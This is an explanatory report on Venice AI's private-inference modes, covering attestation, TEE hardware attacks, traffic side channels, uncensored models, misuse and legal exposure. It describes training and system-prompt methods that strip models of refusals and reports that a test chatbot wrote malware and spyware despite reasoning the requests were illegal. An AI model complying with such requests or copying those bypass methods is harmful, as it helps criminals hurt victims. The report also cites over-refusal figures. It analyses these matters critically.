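A dishonest host could run the model on an ordinary server and claim to be using a TEE. Attestation guards against this. The processor produces a report on what it is running and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, and anyone who receives the report can check the signature.

Cohere, an AI developer that documents a similar system, explains that the evidence shows whether the hardware is genuine, whether its security settings are on, and whether it is running the expected code. For the code check, the report contains measurements, which are short fingerprints of the software that change if the software changes.

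A fingerprint is useful only to someone who knows what it should be. If the host publishes its code, and outsiders can rebuild it and get the same fingerprint, they can read the code to see whether it stores prompts. That would be an improvement on Private mode, where customers have only a promise that their prompts aren't stored. If outsiders can't examine the code, attestation still shows which program is running, but that program could record every prompt.

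### Why TEE mode still lets Venice read prompts

In TEE mode, the nurse's question reaches Venice as readable text, as it does in Anonymous and Private modes. Venice then passes it to the TEE, where the host can't read it. A court order to intercept her messages at Venice's proxy could therefore still capture them in readable form. In E2EE mode, Venice relays only ciphertext, so the same order would produce nothing readable unless Venice also changed the software on her device.

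Venice's partners blurred this difference when they announced the new modes, making claims that contradict Venice's guide. Phala (2026) wrote that neither its operators nor Venice could see prompts in "the new TEE or E2EE mode", and NEAR AI made the same claim about its TEEs without mentioning E2EE.

The model names add to the confusion. Venice's guide shows developers how to send an unencrypted question to a model called "e2ee-qwen3-6-35b-a3b". The "e2ee" prefix means that the model can accept encrypted prompts, but a developer who uses it without encrypting the prompt gets TEE mode.

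### How an E2EE request works

The client is the app or program on the user's side. It carries out most of the protocol in Venice's guide:

1. The client creates a temporary pair of keys. It will share the public key and keep the private key in memory to read the reply.
2. It generates a nonce, a random 32-byte number for this request only, and asks Venice for an attestation report that includes it.
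3. Venice returns the report along with the TEE's public key.
4. The client checks the report and stops if anything is wrong.
5. It creates another temporary key pair for the message and combines the new private key with the TEE's public key to get a shared secret. This is elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman.
6. It runs the secret through HKDF-SHA256, a standard function that turns it into a 256-bit encryption key.
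7. It encrypts the question with AES-256-GCM, which also adds a tag that exposes any tampering.
8. Venice relays the ciphertext. The TEE works out the same secret, decrypts the question and runs the model.
9. The TEE encrypts the reply in pieces, using the client's public key from the first step. The client decrypts each piece as it arrives.

In the fifth step, the client and the TEE agree on a secret even though Venice can see what they exchange. Both use the same publicly known point G on an elliptic curve. The client picks a secret number a and publishes aG, which is G added to itself a times under the curve's rules. The TEE does the same with its own number b and publishes bG. The client multiplies bG by a, the TEE multiplies aG by b, and both get abG, the shared secret. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a or b from aG and bG with today's computers.

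The encryption hides the content of the nurse's message but not its length. According to the code in Venice's guide, the client adds 93 bytes to each message (65 for the public key, 12 for a random number and 16 for the tag) and then writes every byte as two characters. A 300-character question in plain English always becomes 786 characters, so Venice can work out its exact length.

The protocol also doesn't protect old messages if someone later steals the TEE's private key. Each message carries the client's temporary public key, so a thief who had recorded the ciphertext could rebuild the secret and decrypt the message. Replacing the TEE's key often would limit the damage, but Venice doesn't say in its guide how often the key is replaced.

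### What goes wrong without each check

Everything depends on the fourth step, which consists of several separate checks.

| Check | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The nonce matches | Someone could reuse an old report from a machine that has since changed |
| The processor's signature is valid | An ordinary server could send an invented report |
| The fingerprints match the expected software | A genuine TEE could run a program that copies prompts |
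| Debug mode is off | The operator could look inside the TEE |
| The signed report includes the TEE's public key | Venice or the host could substitute its own key |
| The GPU's own report is valid | The model could run on an unprotected GPU |

The public key check is the one that stops Venice from reading the nurse's question. Venice delivers both the report and the key, so without that check it could send a genuine report with its own key. It could then decrypt and read her question, encrypt it again for the real TEE and send it on. She would not notice because she would still get a normal answer.

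The program presented as a complete working example in Venice's guide doesn't make this check. It confirms only that Venice's response contains "verified: true" and repeats the nonce, and a dishonest server could supply both. Later in the guide, Venice warns developers not to rely on the "verified" field and tells them to examine Intel's evidence themselves and confirm that it covers the key. Venice also recommends its ready-made software. But a developer who copied only the example would have encryption that protects against other eavesdroppers but not against Venice.

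The example has another gap in longer conversations. When the client resends the conversation with a new question, it encrypts the user's messages and the system instructions but not the model's earlier answers. If the first answer began "Because you have epilepsy", Venice would receive those words in readable form with the second question.

Developers also need to be able to get an attestation report. *Is private inference real yet?*, an independent site that tests such services, recorded failures for at least two of Venice's E2EE models. For Venice's uncensored model, the server replied that no attestation was available. For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, the request timed out after 60 seconds. These failures don't show that anyone read a prompt, and Venice may have fixed them since. But without a report, a client would have had no evidence that a TEE was there, and a careful client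 would have refused to send anything.

### Who checks in the consumer app

For API customers, the developer's program runs the checks. The nurse uses the app, so Venice's software has to run them for her. Phala reports that Venice shows users the attestation and that they can verify it independently, but few people can interpret an Intel attestation report. Venice's guide covers only the API and doesn't list the checks the app runs.

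A more basic problem with the app is that Venice's server sends the code that encrypts the nurse's question when she opens Venice in her browser. Altered code could send Venice a copy of her question before encrypting it, and attestation wouldn't reveal this because it covers the TEE, not her browser. An outside programmer would have a fair chance of spotting a change Venice made for everyone, but a change for one user, perhaps under a court order, would be much harder to find.

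End-to-end encryption in the browser therefore protects the nurse if Venice is honest but gets hacked or receives a demand for its records, though it protects her less well if Venice chooses or is forced to act against her. A developer who writes a separate client and performs every check gets stronger protection.

### What users give up

Both modes need a paid plan, according to Plushcap's *AI Chatbots With Encryption* (2026), a summary of one of Venice's own posts. They work only with text models, although NEAR AI also promised image models in its announcement. Venice started with 11 open-weight models, including versions of GLM, Qwen and Gemma, and has since added newer ones.

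Claude and OpenAI's closed models aren't available. AI Productivity's *Venice AI Now Offers End-to-End Encrypted Inference via Hardware Enclaves* says this is because closed models can't run in other companies' TEEs. The obstacle is probably more commercial than technical. A TEE hides both the model's parameters and the user's prompts from the host, but the developers would still have to agree to put their models there.

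TEE mode keeps web search, file uploads and memory because Venice can read the text. E2EE mode disables all three, along with summaries and Venice's own system instructions. Some models can still use outside tools in this mode, but the client sends the tool descriptions unencrypted. jc-aiwiki's *Venice AI Private Inference*, a set of notes on a June 2026 video, describes E2EE as a beta feature with slower responses.

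Losing web search matters to the nurse because she wants to know whether her suspension was legal, and the model can't look up recent changes to her state's employment law. She could search for the law herself, but that would reveal her interest to the company that runs the search engine.

### Attacks on the hardware

In autumn 2025 researchers published three ways to attack TEEs with an interposer, a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory. Battering RAM and WireTap targeted servers with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail was the first to work on the newer DDR5, according to The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025). All three require physical access to the machine.

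TEE.fail is the most relevant to Venice because it defeats Intel TDX. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to server processors' use of deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data in the same place always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can't read the data directly but can notice when it repeats. Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers didn't have this flaw but could protect only 512 megabytes. The newer design protects up to a terabyte, and large models need that much room.

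The team built its interposer for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The researchers watched for repeated ciphertext while a fully updated Intel server signed a report, and recovered the secret key it used for attestation. They could then sign a report claiming that any computer was a genuine TEE running any software they liked.

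They also tested the attack on dstack, the Phala software that runs Venice's protected models, and broke the guarantees that TDX gives every application built on dstack. In one example, they ran a chat interface for a language model with no TEE protection. It still passed NVIDIA's attestation because they presented another computer's report as their own.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, puts the TEE.fail attack at about 15 minutes and the WireTap attack at under 45. WireTap broke SGX, an older Intel technology. Phala responded by shutting down its SGX machines and switching to Intel TDX and NVIDIA's technology. TEE.fail, which undermines both, came out four weeks after WireTap.

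Secret Labs, another company that runs TEEs, points out that an outsider with a stolen attestation key would still need to redirect users' messages to a fraudulent server. Venice and its hosts, the companies that E2EE is supposed to keep out, wouldn't need to redirect anything because the traffic already passes through their systems.

Other attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret from which a chip derives its attestation key. Venice's guide mentions Intel hardware, but Phala says its network may use either Intel or AMD. The Ritual employee's essay describes a second attack, BadAML, in which the host hides instructions in the configuration tables that a virtual machine reads at startup. Intel TDX can include those tables in its fingerprints, so a client that checks the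 fingerprints properly should detect the change.

### How manufacturers and operators replied

Intel and AMD regard physical attacks like TEE.fail as outside what their products are meant to prevent. SC Media reported that neither planned a fix. Intel told the researchers that an update can't change the memory encryption in existing processors, so those processors will remain vulnerable.

Phala (2025) told customers they were fully protected because nobody can carry out the attack remotely and its servers sit in guarded data centres with biometric locks and video surveillance. This is a reasonable answer to the threat of break-ins, but it is less convincing about insiders who already have access to the data centres. Phala's announcement about Venice also described "a global network of hardware providers", and each additional provider is another company whose staff can reach the machines.

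Phala conceded that attestation doesn't show where a machine is. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) argues that customers need separate proof that the machine is in an identifiable provider's facility. Phala, NEAR and others have formed a group, Proof of Cloud, to provide this proof by keeping lists of processors in approved data centres. If the nurse's client checked such a list, it could reject a report signed with a key stolen from a machine elsewhere. The checks in Venice's guide don't include location.

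NEAR AI has also arranged for Intel to verify its attestation reports, so customers don't have to rely on the company that runs the hardware. This is a sensible improvement, but it may not stop a forged report, because TEE.fail's forgeries carry a valid signature and passed Intel's standard verification.

TEE mode is still useful despite these weaknesses. In Private mode, a host's employee could copy thousands of conversations with an ordinary software change. With a properly checked TEE, the same employee would usually have to attach a device to a running server without colleagues noticing. Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google before moving to Apple, argues that customers shouldn't expect TEEs to remove the need to trust the host. The Ritual employee's essay quotes her as saying that TEEs are valuable because they make it too expensive to force a host to disclose customers'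 data.

### Guessing the topic from encrypted traffic

Someone on the same Wi-Fi network can learn about a conversation without breaking into a TEE or decrypting anything. Chatbots usually send their answers a few words at a time, and encryption hides the words but not the size or timing of each piece. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tests whether those patterns reveal the topic of a user's question.

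The two Microsoft researchers used a language model to help write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering. They sent each version 100 times to 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the encrypted answers. They then trained software to identify the money laundering conversations by packet size and timing, and tested it on versions of the question left out of the training data.

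The researchers projected the results to a network where only one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering. They estimated that an eavesdropper could catch a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms for 17 of the 28 models, and half for eight models, including the open-weight DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick.

Those projections are uncertain. Even if the software had raised no false alarms on the 11,716 unrelated questions, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,900. At that rate, in a group of 10,000 conversations, the software would raise two or three false alarms and have a one-in-five chance of catching the real target, so only about 7% of the flagged conversations would be about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or also advise reading the estimates cautiously. The experiment does clearly show that the patterns contain information about the topic and that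 the attack works better with more training data.

Whisper Leak requires only a view of the traffic, which an internet provider, a government or the owner of a Wi-Fi network would have. If the nurse asks her question on the hospital's network, the hospital could see that she was using Venice and, with suitable training data, might guess that she was asking about employment law. McDonald and Bar Or describe an earlier attack, by Weiss and colleagues in 2024, that went further and reconstructed plausible versions of a chatbot's replies from the lengths of their words. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026) includes another attack that infers content from changes in a model's response time.

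E2EE probably doesn't prevent this. The researchers didn't test Venice, but its protocol adds the same 93 bytes to every piece of a reply and then doubles the length. If the TEE sent one word at a time, a three-letter word would take 192 characters and an eight-letter word 202. Venice also sees those sizes and knows whose account they belong to. It can't read the nurse's conversation in E2EE mode, but it could try to guess the subject from the sizes.

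The usual remedy is to add random text to each piece of the reply to disguise its length. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft and xAI had all introduced protections by November 2025. When the researchers tested random text on one model, the attack's score fell from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% is perfect. That is still a high score, though Microsoft considers the remaining risk no longer practical. Sending words in groups of five and inserting fake packets had similarly modest effects on a closely related version of the model. Venice's guide doesn't mention any of these measures.

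Microsoft suggests that worried users connect through a VPN or choose services that deliver the whole answer at once. A VPN would hide the traffic patterns from the hospital, though not from Venice. Getting the whole answer at once conflicts with Venice's advice to stream replies in E2EE mode.

### Who can read a prompt in each mode

The table assumes that the companies' software works as they describe and that nobody has broken into the user's device.

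| Mode | Can Venice read the prompt? | Can the company running the model read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Yes | Yes, and it may keep a copy |
| Private | Yes | Yes, but it promises to delete it |
| TEE | Yes | No, unless someone defeats the hardware |
| E2EE | No, if the client makes every check | No, unless someone defeats the hardware |

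## Models with few content restrictions, and the risk of misuse

Venice sells both privacy and freedom from content restrictions, and a company that can't read a prompt can't check it for abuse. How much freedom customers get depends on the model they pick. Venice can loosen the restrictions on an open-weight model, but it has to accept the limits that developers put on closed ones.

### What "uncensored" means

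Chatbots refuse requests mainly because their developers train them to. After training a model to predict text, a developer trains it on sample conversations, some of which show it declining dangerous or offensive requests. Anyone who has the model's parameters can make refusals rare by training it further on samples in which it answers such requests.

Dolphin, a team that makes such models, worked with Venice to do this to Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French developer Mistral. The result, Venice Uncensored, became Venice's default text model in 2025. Dolphin released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone download, alter and resell it. Bankless reported that version 1.2 came out in April 2026 and can also interpret images and handle four times as much text. Dolphin and Venice also made a role-play version. Dolphin's *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF* describes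 two rounds of training on additional text, followed by a light round on sample conversations.

Venice Uncensored refused 2.2% of requests in a test, compared with 71% for Claude and 64% for GPT-4o-mini, according to OpenRouter's *New Privacy-Focused Provider Drop*. The test must have used prompts likely to provoke refusals, since Claude doesn't refuse anywhere near that share of ordinary questions. The figures suggest that Dolphin's training worked, but a customer with an ordinary request, such as help with a spreadsheet, would see no difference.

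Users can also loosen other open-weight models by editing the system prompt, the instructions given to a model before a conversation starts. Venice calls this God Mode and puts no limit on the instructions, according to its help page *What is God Mode?*. Developers can switch off Venice's own system prompt through the API, according to Continue, which makes coding software. In March 2025 Venice rewrote its default prompts after users complained of censorship by Mistral and Qwen models, a staff member wrote in the feedback board thread *More consistant System Prompt Influence*. A model may still refuse requests, because new instructions don't change its parameters.

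Closed models on Venice are still subject to their developers' limits. Jack writes in *Why are my videos being blocked?* that when a customer's video fails to appear, the cause is the developer's content policy, which Venice doesn't control. A customer who came to Venice for uncensored AI and chose Sora would get OpenAI's rules, which are especially strict, as are Google's for Veo.

### The filters that remain

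Venice filters images more than text. A user who wanted stricter controls pointed out in *Expanding Safe Venice mode to include LLM inputs/outputs* that the company's safe mode hid adult pictures but didn't cover written conversations.

| What the customer uses | Limit at the start | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Venice Uncensored | The few refusals left after training | The customer, in part, through the system prompt |
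| Other open-weight text models | Refusals from the developer's training | The customer, in part, through the system prompt |
| Images in the app | Mature Filter on | A Pro subscriber |
| Images through the API | Adult images blurred | Any API customer |
| Image models tuned for adult content | No images that may include children | Only Venice |
| Closed models | The developer's content policy | Only the developer |

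Turning off the Mature Filter in the app requires a Pro account, according to Jack's *How do I disable the Mature Filter?*. The API has no such requirement. Venice's *Image generation*, a guide for developers, explains that one setting removes the blur for any API user and recommends several models made for adult images. Developers who build other apps on Venice therefore decide what their users see and whether to check users' ages.

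Venice's firmest limit on its own models is the block on images of children. In *Venice incorrectly flagging image prompts as inappropriate when using Z-Image Turbo only*, a customer quoted the block's message and complained that it appeared even when the prompt described an adult. The same prompts went through on every other model. Venice evidently runs a stricter check on the model most likely to produce sexual images and accepts some false alarms, which is sensible for this kind of content.

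Another subscriber, who restores film covers, complained in *Learn the difference between mainstream photo editing and stop blocking content* that an update had made Venice reject a cover from a mainstream 1991 film. Both complaints are about wrongly blocked images, so they can't show how many harmful ones get through. Venice doesn't appear to have published an error rate.

Photo editing carries a different danger because customers can upload pictures of real people. Venice offers an editing model that it labels uncensored, and a block on images of children does not protect adults who never agreed to appear in sexual pictures.

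### Finding abuse without stored prompts

A provider that keeps conversations can search them later. If police tell it about a fraud, it can find the fraudster's messages, look for other accounts with similar messages, and ban them all. Venice can't do this because it promises not to keep any text.

Venice can still check each prompt as it arrives, without storing it. Software could score a prompt for signs of child abuse material, block it, add one to a counter on the customer's account and then discard the text. Venice could suspend the account after, say, ten blocked prompts. It already runs some checks of this kind, since it tells developers when an image request has broken a content rule, but it hasn't said whether repeated violations lead to a ban.

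Such a counter would miss abuse spread across messages that each look innocent. Someone preparing a romance scam might use three separate chats to ask for a friendly greeting, a story about a lost wallet and a polite request for a loan. Venice's metadata would show only the time, model and length of each request.

Bans are also easy to evade. In *Restructure docs*, a proposed rewrite of Venice's documentation, Aquino (2026) explains that the company uses the IP address, time zone and browser type of people without accounts to prevent abuse. Aquino also advises users to hide their IP address with a VPN and sign up with a disposable email address, which helps banned fraudsters as much as dissidents.

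With end-to-end encryption (E2EE), Venice can't even check prompts when they arrive, because it relays only ciphertext. Joshua Mo's March 2026 addition to the same draft lists a version of Venice Uncensored among the E2EE models, so a customer can use the model that refuses least in the most private mode. Any filter would have to be built into the user's app or the TEE. E2EE mode covers only text models, so it can't be used for image generation.

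Other privacy services have accepted more scanning. DuckDuckGo has an outside company scan all uploads to its chatbot for child sexual abuse material. It keeps and reports only what the scan flags. Venice could adopt the same policy for uploads without building an archive of ordinary conversations.

### What a closed-model developer can see and do

A developer such as Anthropic can read and refuse any prompt that arrives from Venice in Anonymous mode, but it can't easily tell who sent it because all the requests come under Venice's credentials. Forty attempts to write malware could come from one persistent criminal or from 40 students on a security course.

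Anthropic told Reuters, for *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, that it may suspend or terminate access when it detects someone using Claude for fraud. When a customer uses Claude through Venice, the account belongs to Venice. Anthropic could ask Venice to identify the customer, perhaps by matching the time and length of a request, or it could cut off all Venice customers from Claude. Venice has a strong reason to help, since it could otherwise lose access for all its customers.

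OpenAI offers a more precise tool, a scrambled identifier that developers can attach to each user's requests. It lets OpenAI link those requests and block one person without learning a name. If Venice sent these identifiers, abuse would be easier to trace, but OpenAI could also connect a customer's medical question with a legal question the same person asked a month earlier. Whether or not developers send identifiers, OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* tells those of every size to assess how people could use their products to abuse children, and to start as early as possible.

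Zero data retention doesn't necessarily stop a developer from looking for abuse. DigitalOcean, which also resells closed models, warns that Anthropic may run risk classifiers on its customers' traffic even without keeping the text. Anthropic is working on an arrangement in which business customers store 30 days of conversations on their own servers or with a cloud provider and monitor them with Anthropic's software. If Anthropic required this of Venice, Venice would have to either store the conversations it promises not to keep or stop selling the affected models.

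### Tests and reports of misuse

The most direct test of Venice comes from Certo, which sells software for detecting spyware on phones. Its researchers asked the chatbot for a phishing email, a program that records keystrokes, ransomware and an Android app that secretly records sound. Taylor reports in *Unleashed AI* that the chatbot complied each time, though it added an ethical warning to the ransomware.

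Before writing the spyware, the model displayed reasoning that described the request as illegal and unethical. It still concluded that it had to answer, because its instructions were to respond even to harmful questions. This is the most damaging detail in the test because it suggests that a system prompt, and not only the model's training, led it to comply.

The test was small, with one or two prompts of each kind and no count of failures. Taylor expects that ChatGPT, unlike Venice, would refuse the same requests, but she doesn't report trying them on it. She calls the code functional but doesn't describe testing it on a real device. Certo also sells a detector, which the article advertises next to the warning about Venice.

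Other chatbots weren't as strict as that contrast implies, at least about phishing. Reuters and the researcher Fred Heiding got several mainstream chatbots to help write scam emails, and tested emails from five of them on 108 people. Certo's malware and spyware results are therefore better evidence than its phishing email that Venice differs from other chatbots.

Taylor also found users of hacking forums recommending Venice as private and uncensored. Criminals had paid hundreds or thousands of euros for earlier tools such as WormGPT, while Venice cost $18 a month. The forum posts show interest in Venice, but not that anyone used it to commit a crime.

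Security companies disagree somewhat about how much criminals want such models. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* found that criminals were increasingly using uncensored models, models built for crime, and tricks that get past the safeguards of ordinary chatbots. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* concluded that at the end of 2025 the underground market still relied mainly on those tricks, despite frequent claims to offer uncensored alternatives. Criminals may prefer a more capable model even if they have to get past its safeguards.

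The public record on Venice itself is thin, consisting of Certo's handful of prompts, some forum posts and complaints from customers who mostly wanted fewer blocks. There seems to be no publicly known case of a regulator acting against the company, an app store removing it or a prosecution centred on its service. Venice keeps no prompts, so it couldn't produce reliable figures on misuse, and the lack of known cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a company that searches its records.

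### The case for fewer restrictions

Voorhees defends Venice with the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech, and the Fourth, which protects people from unreasonable searches. Both restrict the government, so OpenAI breaks neither when it refuses a request or stores a conversation. His argument works better as one about principle. If people increasingly read, write and think with chatbots, rules set by three or four companies can limit what they explore as effectively as a law could, without a court to review them. US courts also give weaker protection to many records that people share with a company, so a service that keeps no records gives its users privacy that the Fourth Amendment doesn't guarantee.

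In its statement of purpose, preserved in a copy of its About page, Venice accuses the major AI providers of restricting "what you're permitted to know". There is evidence that models refuse requests for lawful speech. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, compared how models handled requests to satirise or justify violence under permissive and restrictive speech laws. Its *Prompt Refusal Rates By Model, Violent Material Prompts Only* (2026) found that the models largely refused in both settings. A satirist would therefore get little more help in a country that protects such work than in one that bans it.

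The people most hindered by a cautious filter often have good reasons to ask. A novelist needs a convincing murderer, a security trainer needs a realistic phishing email, and a nurse who reported a dosing error may want to know how large an overdose would have been fatal. A library would lend each of them a book on the subject without asking why. Treating users as adults means accepting, as a library does, that some will lie about their reasons.

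This argument is persuasive for information and fiction, but less so for finished tools and pictures of other people. A woman whose colleague makes a sexual image of her doesn't benefit from his freedom as an adult, and a person can install working spyware without any further expertise.

### What a hosted service adds to a download

Voorhees's defenders can also point out that closing Venice wouldn't make its models disappear. Anyone can download Venice Uncensored, and Dolphin offers its own chat website. The argument is strongest for models small enough to run at home. Venice Uncensored has 24 billion parameters, which take up about 12 gigabytes when compressed to four bits each, a common format for home use. That fits on a good gaming computer, where a determined criminal could run the model with no company watching and no billing record.

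Not every model in the catalogue can run on an ordinary home computer. Qwen3-235B, which Venice has offered as its large text model, would need about 118 gigabytes of memory at the same compression. Venice also works on a phone and needs no setup. OpenRouter lists Venice Uncensored at $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.90 per million output tokens. At those prices, writing 10,000 emails of 400 tokens, each from a 300-token request, would cost $4.20.

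That convenience matters to impulsive, unskilled or merely curious people, who would not get past a download. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers had been combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency found that their methods were not new, only faster, cheaper and more persistent, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

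This finding weakens the defence that the same model is available elsewhere. If AI mostly helps attackers by saving them time and money, a service that saves them more of both adds to the harm. But the reported findings concern cheap open models in general, so they don't show that attackers favour Venice. A careful attacker has a reason to avoid it, since the company holds billing records and an IP address, which no one else would receive if the attacker ran a model on a home computer.

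As a host, Venice can block a category of request for every customer at any time, which nobody can do for the copies of Venice Uncensored already on people's computers. Shutting Venice down would probably achieve little because the model can be downloaded, but that doesn't excuse the company from running the checks that only a host can run.

### Laws that could apply

Ludditus' *Venice, Wyoming*, a hostile personal blog, reports that Venice's terms name a Wyoming company and makes much of the company's mail-drop address. A company whose staff all work remotely has an innocent reason to use such an address. Because the company is registered in Wyoming, US law applies to it more directly than any other country's.

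**United States.** Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most liability for content that someone else provides. Courts haven't settled whether it covers text or pictures generated by a company's own AI system. Venice's position is weaker than a web forum's, because it helped make a model that refuses fewer requests. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's death proceed, and declined at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Venice has a better defence against claims that it assisted a crime. The Supreme Court ruled in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) that a company isn't liable for aiding wrongdoers merely because it offers the public a general service that some people misuse.

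Online providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material when they learn of it, but federal law doesn't require them to search for it. A service that keeps no prompts will rarely learn of any. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of real people without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This requirement doesn't apply to pictures stored only in a customer's browser, but it might apply to Venice's Social Feed, where Bankless reported in 2025 that users could share their work. California also regulates companion chatbots, which could include Venice's role-play characters.

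**United Kingdom.** The Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services and publishers of pornography. The regulator, Ofcom, has said that generative AI tools can fall into any of these groups and that sites offering AI-made pornography must use highly effective age checks. When Parliament passed the act in 2023, it didn't cover private conversations with a chatbot that doesn't search the web, and in February 2026 the government promised to close that gap. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so a company with revenue of $100 million could be fined up to £18 million. Since February 2026, it has also been an offence in England and Wales to create an intimate image of an adult without consent.

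**European Union.** The Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to act on notices of illegal material. It exempts small firms from some of its duties for platforms. Venice has fewer than 50 employees but would not qualify, because its revenue far exceeds the €10 million limit. The AI Act requires providers to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot and to mark AI-made images in a form software can detect. Its heavier duties for makers of general-purpose models probably don't apply to Venice Uncensored, since the European Commission's guidance applies them to a modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. EU countries have until June 2027 to make sharing sexual deepfakes a crime.

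Payment companies may act sooner than any of these authorities. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models, banned models of real people in 2025, citing new laws and pressure from payment processors. Venice accepts crypto, which card companies can't block, but most of its paying customers use ordinary money. They depend on the same card networks as Civitai did, and many reach Venice through Apple's and Google's app stores.

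## The evidence of demand for private AI, and the competition

Dragonfly's case for investing is that a company delivering AI gains unusual power, because it sees users' inner lives, can hand over their conversations and can decide who gets access. Archetype makes the same argument more dramatically, warning that AI could become a faculty that institutions "meter, log, and switch off at will".

Someone could agree with Dragonfly's whole description of the danger and still keep using ChatGPT. The investors profit only if people worry about that danger, move at least some of their questions to another service, pay for it, and pick Venice over its rivals.

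### Chat logs in court

In July 2025, news organisations and other plaintiffs suing OpenAI for copyright infringement asked a federal court in New York for 120 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, then proposed to search that sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, and District Judge Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

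Both judges accepted that conversations unrelated to the plaintiffs' articles could still matter, for example to OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use. They thought the smaller sample, the removal of personal details and a court order limiting use of the material protected users well enough. Stein also gave weight to users having typed the text into ChatGPT voluntarily and to OpenAI's undisputed right to keep it. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output.

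These orders are good evidence for Venice's design. OpenAI had tens of billions of conversations to hand over because it stored them, and a company that deletes text after answering would have none. But the 20 million conversations, which date from December 2022 to November 2024, exclude those of business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Any requests that Venice or another app had sent through OpenAI's API would therefore have been left out.

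Courts can also make a company keep data. In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and the obligation lasted until September. Venice would have to contest a similar order or break its main promise.

A criminal case in the same court has more to do with how individuals use chatbots. After Bradley Heppner, a company executive, learned that he was the target of a fraud investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. The judge, Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, ruled that prosecutors could read them. He gave several reasons:

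- Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough by itself to defeat attorney–client privilege.
- Anthropic's privacy policy let it train on conversations and disclose them to the authorities, so Heppner couldn't reasonably expect confidentiality.
- Heppner's lawyers hadn't told him to use Claude, so the reports didn't qualify for the separate protection that covers a lawyer's preparation for a case.

Venice could have helped Heppner only with the second point, and it might not have kept the reports from investigators. The FBI found about 31 documents recording his conversations when it searched his home, so it didn't need to ask Anthropic for them. A similar search could find the chat history on a Venice user's device.

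The law may develop in Venice's favour. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* notes that Rakoff's decision concerned a public chatbot, and that courts may treat business services that promise confidentiality differently. It also cites *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which another court protected legal work prepared with AI.

TechSpot's *ChatGPT conversations could end up in court* reports that police also find chats on people's phones, often because the owner agrees to a search. Prosecutors have used such conversations as evidence of a suspect's state of mind. When they charged Jonathan Rinderknecht with starting a fire that grew into California's Palisades Fire, they cited his questions to ChatGPT. After calling 911, he had asked whether a person is at fault if a cigarette starts a fire, according to ABC 17 News.

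Direct government demands for stored chats are rare. Between July and December 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for conversation content and disclosed data from 84 accounts, according to OpenAI's *Government requests for user data*. Another 224 requests sought only details such as names and payment records, and led to disclosures about 307 accounts. OpenAI disclosed content from more than four times as many accounts as in the same period a year earlier.

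But ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, so 84 accounts is about one in ten million. The count omits civil cases and the reports OpenAI makes to police on its own initiative, and OpenAI hasn't said how many such reports it makes. Even so, the average user has little reason to change chatbots for fear of a warrant, though journalists, activists and people in legal disputes have more.

That could change if police began asking OpenAI for everyone who had typed a particular prompt, as they have asked Google for everyone who searched for particular words. The October 2025 warrant for OpenAI to identify a user from known prompts raised that fear, but Stanford CIS considered it properly limited to one user.

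### The lawsuits over tracking

Advertising affects far more people than police requests do. On 5 May 2026 a California resident, Saje Lim, sued OpenAI, alleging that it shared ChatGPT queries with Meta and Google, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026) reported. Lim dropped the case eight days later without a ruling, according to p4sc4l's *When a user communicated with ChatGPT*. On the same day, another Californian, Amargo Couture, filed a nearly identical suit on behalf of everyone in the United States who had used the ChatGPT website.

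The alleged leak involves conversation titles, not whole conversations. ChatGPT gives each conversation a short title and displays it on the browser tab. Couture alleges that Meta's tracking code copied this title and sent it to Meta with a cookie identifying the user's Facebook account. Google's code allegedly sent the title to Google with data that could be matched to a Google account. The complaint's example of a title is "Super Bowl 2005 Winner", according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* (2026).

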